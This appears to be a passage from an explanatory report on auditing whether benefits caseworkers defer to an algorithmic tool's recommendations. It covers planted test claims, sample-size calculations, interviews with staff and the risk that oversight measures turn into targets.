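If caseworkers had been reaching their own answers, their refusal rate for such claims would almost certainly not have risen from 6% to 97% from one year to the next. A general tightening of policy would probably have raised refusals between 55 and 59 too. The advice therefore changed about nine in ten decisions in this band.

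These are borderline claims, though, and advice is supposed to influence the decision when a case could reasonably be decided either way. Caseworkers may also have understood the lower threshold as an instruction from management, as the immigration officers in Hausman's study may have. The auditor has to plant errors to learn what happens when the file plainly contradicts the advice.

### Planting claims that belong to nobody

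Planting wrong advice on a real claim could deprive someone of money, so the auditor invents the claimants. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar method at the Houston Forensic Science Center, which tests evidence mainly for the city's police. The center's quality division prepares mock cases with known answers and submits them as ordinary police evidence, aiming for about 5% of each section's workload.

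Analysts spotted 51 of the 901 mock cases they completed between 2015 and 2018. Small details gave some away, such as handwriting too neat for a police officer, consecutive case numbers, and a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would hold it. The benefits auditor therefore makes the planted claims by copying closed ones, changing the names and dates but keeping the spelling mistakes. The payment system blocks the planted claims, so none are paid.

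The auditor plants few errors and spreads them out, because people miss more when there is little to find. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), researchers slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, and the radiologists missed 30% of them. When six of those radiologists read the same images in one sitting, where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%. The two settings also differed in other ways, but an announced test full of errors will probably overstate how many errors staff catch on an ordinary day.

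### How many errors to plant

The auditor wants to compare wrong refusals with wrong awards, since caseworkers seem readier to override one than the other. The standard formula, given in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026), depends on the two catch rates the test should be able to tell apart. For 20% and 60%, it gives

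n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.2)² = 7.84 × 0.40 ÷ 0.16 ≈ 20.

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, so the test will detect a difference this large four times in five. Smaller differences require much larger samples. Telling 20% from 40%, for example, takes 79 errors in each group.

The formula assumes independent results, which fails if the same person handles several planted errors. The correction is to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of errors per person and the ICC measures how alike one person's results are. With four errors each and an ICC of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.6, and each group needs 32 errors. The agency has 40 caseworkers, so the auditor gives each one error, drawing lots to decide who gets a wrong refusal and who gets a wrong award. Each caseworker also gets one planted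 claim with correct advice, to check whether planted files provoke overrides simply because they look odd. The 80 planted claims, spread over four months, make up just over 1% of the office's work.

The auditor also has to decide in advance what counts as a catch. At the Houston laboratory, all 901 results were satisfactory, but a satisfactory result can be inconclusive. In *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022), examiners at the same laboratory made no wrong identifications or eliminations, but they called about 40% of comparisons inconclusive. In the benefits office, sending the claim to a colleague with a note about the contradiction counts as a catch, while leaving it in the queue doesn't.

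Caseworkers catch 4 of the 20 wrong refusals and 12 of the 20 wrong awards, and they override 1 of the 40 correct recommendations. If they had rejected refusals at random at their usual override rate, they would have caught none or perhaps one of the 20 wrong ones, so the four catches suggest that some caseworkers are checking the recommendations. The catch rate for wrong refusals has an interval from 6% to 44%, which meets the rule for binding advice. The interval for wrong awards runs from 36% to 81%, which leaves that result undecided.

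### An error that is serious but rare

Twenty errors are far too few for a mistake that must almost never get through. Suppose the tool wrongly recommends refusal in 1 case in 1,000, or 20 a year, because a hospital stay interrupted the claimant's income records. A random sample of 200 files has only an 18% chance of containing any of these errors. The auditor would need about 3,000 files for a 95% chance of finding even one, so searching the records for claimants with a recent hospital stay is better.

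To show that caseworkers catch at least 95% of these errors, the agency needs 60 tests without a miss, because 3 ÷ 60 = 5%, or 93 tests with one miss. Waiting for 60 natural cases would take three years. Planting 60 in one year would quadruple the number of cases, so staff might start to look out for them. The agency would do better to program the tool to give no recommendation when the records show a recent hospital stay.

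### Fieldwork on a contradiction

The log and the seeded test now seem to conflict. Of the 16 caseworkers who accepted a wrong refusal, 13 had opened the document that contradicted it. They may have overlooked the contradiction, or seen it and let the refusal stand. Experts can notice an error and still not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and disagreed with 44% of the planted errors, but rarely changed their own ratings.

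The auditor starts by checking whether the errors were visible. The 20 caseworkers who had received wrong awards decide the other group's 20 files in one sitting, with the recommendations removed, and get 17 right. They know it is a test, which probably helps them, but the gap between 17 and 4 is much wider than the gap between the radiologists' two settings.

After the test, the auditor interviews the 16 caseworkers who accepted a wrong refusal, which is within the 9 to 20 interviews that Naqvi and colleagues give as typical for a homogeneous group. Nine of the caseworkers say they noticed the contradiction. Some may be saying this with hindsight, but several add that team leaders tend to send back overrides of refusals, which delays the claim and counts against the team's clearance figures.

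The auditor can check this because the case system stores team leaders' changes in a separate table. Caseworkers had tried to override 110 refusals, and team leaders reversed 50 of those overrides. Team leaders reversed 10 of the 350 overrides of awards. The final records showed only the remaining overrides, 60 for refusals and 340 for awards.

### The verdict, and what would change it

The agency's refusal recommendations are binding in practice. Caseworkers follow them in most cases where the file plainly shows that the claimant is entitled, although the rules allow them to depart and most of them can recognise the error unaided. The approval step is a large part of the reason, so training in automation bias would probably change little. The agency could require team leaders to give a written reason for sending an override back, then repeat the test with 20 new errors. That is enough to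 detect a rise from 20% to 60%, but the test could miss a smaller one.

The verdict depends heavily on how many of the 20 wrong refusals the caseworkers caught.

| Errors caught | 95% interval | Verdict under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 6% to 44% | Binding |
| 10 of 20 | 27% to 73% | Undecided, plant more errors |
| 15 of 20 | 51% to 91% | Not binding in clear cases |

With 15 catches, the two estimates would conflict. The planted errors would suggest that caseworkers catch between 51% and 91% of wrong refusals, while the reviewers' reading of the files suggests that they catch between 11% and 41% of real ones. The planted errors might have been more obvious than real ones, the caseworkers might have recognised the planted claims, or the reviewers might have been too quick to call a refusal wrong. The auditor would then spend the remaining money on having a third reviewer read the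 disputed files and on planting subtler errors. The agency could say that its staff catch glaring mistakes, but not that they catch most of the tool's mistakes.

The conclusion also depends on how caseworkers did in the sitting without recommendations. If they had got only 6 of the 20 files right, their acceptance of wrong refusals would be weak evidence of deference, because they would have made many of the same mistakes without the tool. They would need training in the benefit rules.

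Planners often have to assume such a catch rate because nobody has measured it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates using AI to review cases in SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, and assumes that human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags. Reviewing only the flagged cases would bring 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate if reviewers corrected 60% of those errors, and 21 if they corrected all of them.

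### When the measures become targets

Staff and managers who are judged on these measures have a reason to improve the numbers without improving the decisions. This can happen even if management never intended to set a target. When someone in the UK disputes a benefit decision, the Department for Work and Pensions first reviews it in a "mandatory reconsideration." In 2017, according to The Independent's *Department for Work and Pensions 'has outrageous target'*, the department disclosed a performance indicator for these reviews: "80 per cent of the original decisions are to be upheld."

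Disability Rights UK's *DWP has 80% targets for refusing benefit reconsiderations* (2017) reports that staff refused 87.5% of requests to reconsider benefit decisions in the year to March 2017. The same charity's *Victory for claimants as Government agrees to reform PIP & ESA process* reports that a parliamentary committee heard of "pressure to turn out numbers" and of reviewers who rubber-stamped the first decision. In Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2018), a minister replied that the 80% figure had never been a target, and that the department had used it only to spot areas where first decisions might be poor and had since dropped it. No algorithm was involved, but the case shows how an agreement rate can become a quota. Reviewers could have reached 87.5% by chasing the indicator or by finding most decisions sound.

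A quota for overrides is no better, because caseworkers could meet it by overriding at random, as the staff of Office B did. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight and recommends combining such figures with reviews of individual cases. The agency should therefore not set a target for the override rate, but have reviewers grade random samples of overrides and agreements every quarter.

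A caseworker can easily pad her review times by leaving files open. The best guard is to check whether she spends more time on the files that contradict the advice, because she can't fake that difference without identifying those files.

Required reasons tend to turn into stock phrases. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) counted the reasons doctors recorded for overriding 4.2 million medication alerts in two Saudi hospitals (*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*). For 38% of the overrides, the doctor chose "no overridden reason selected," and for another 43%, "physician approved override." Of the 13,461 reasons that doctors typed themselves, 68% were nonsense such as "CCCC."

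Even a sensible reason may be untrue. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, checked 121 justified overrides of drug-interaction alerts in which the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient. The charts showed monitoring in only 43. An auditor can check any reason that implies an action in the same way, for example by looking for a record of the call when the reason given is "called the claimant." *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists further safeguards, including written reasons for agreement as well as disagreement.

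Seeded errors can be gamed too, since a manager whose bonus depends on the catch rate could warn the team or ask for easy errors. Houston gives analysts a gift card for spotting a mock case and charges them $1 for a wrong guess. It uses their explanations to make better cases, but Hundl and colleagues report that the reward made analysts hyperaware of the programme. The auditor should separately count errors that staff recognised as tests, because catching those is weak evidence of what staff would catch on an ordinary day.

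### Who should hold the data

The people being evaluated should not be able to choose the sample, learn the answers or edit the log. In Houston, the quality division is separate from the testing sections and reports directly to executive management, but the firearms section's own managers create its mock cases and decide whether the results are satisfactory. Hundl and colleagues suggest at least two full-time staff for the programme.

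In the benefits agency, an audit unit that reports to the director would keep the list of planted claims, the reviewers' grades and a copy of the log that operations managers can't change. An outside researcher would hold the interview notes, so a caseworker could admit to letting a wrong refusal stand without her team leader finding out. Managers would see results for the whole office, and each caseworker would see her own. The audit unit might still want to please the director, who chose the tool, so the agency should publish the verdict rule before the test and the counts after it.
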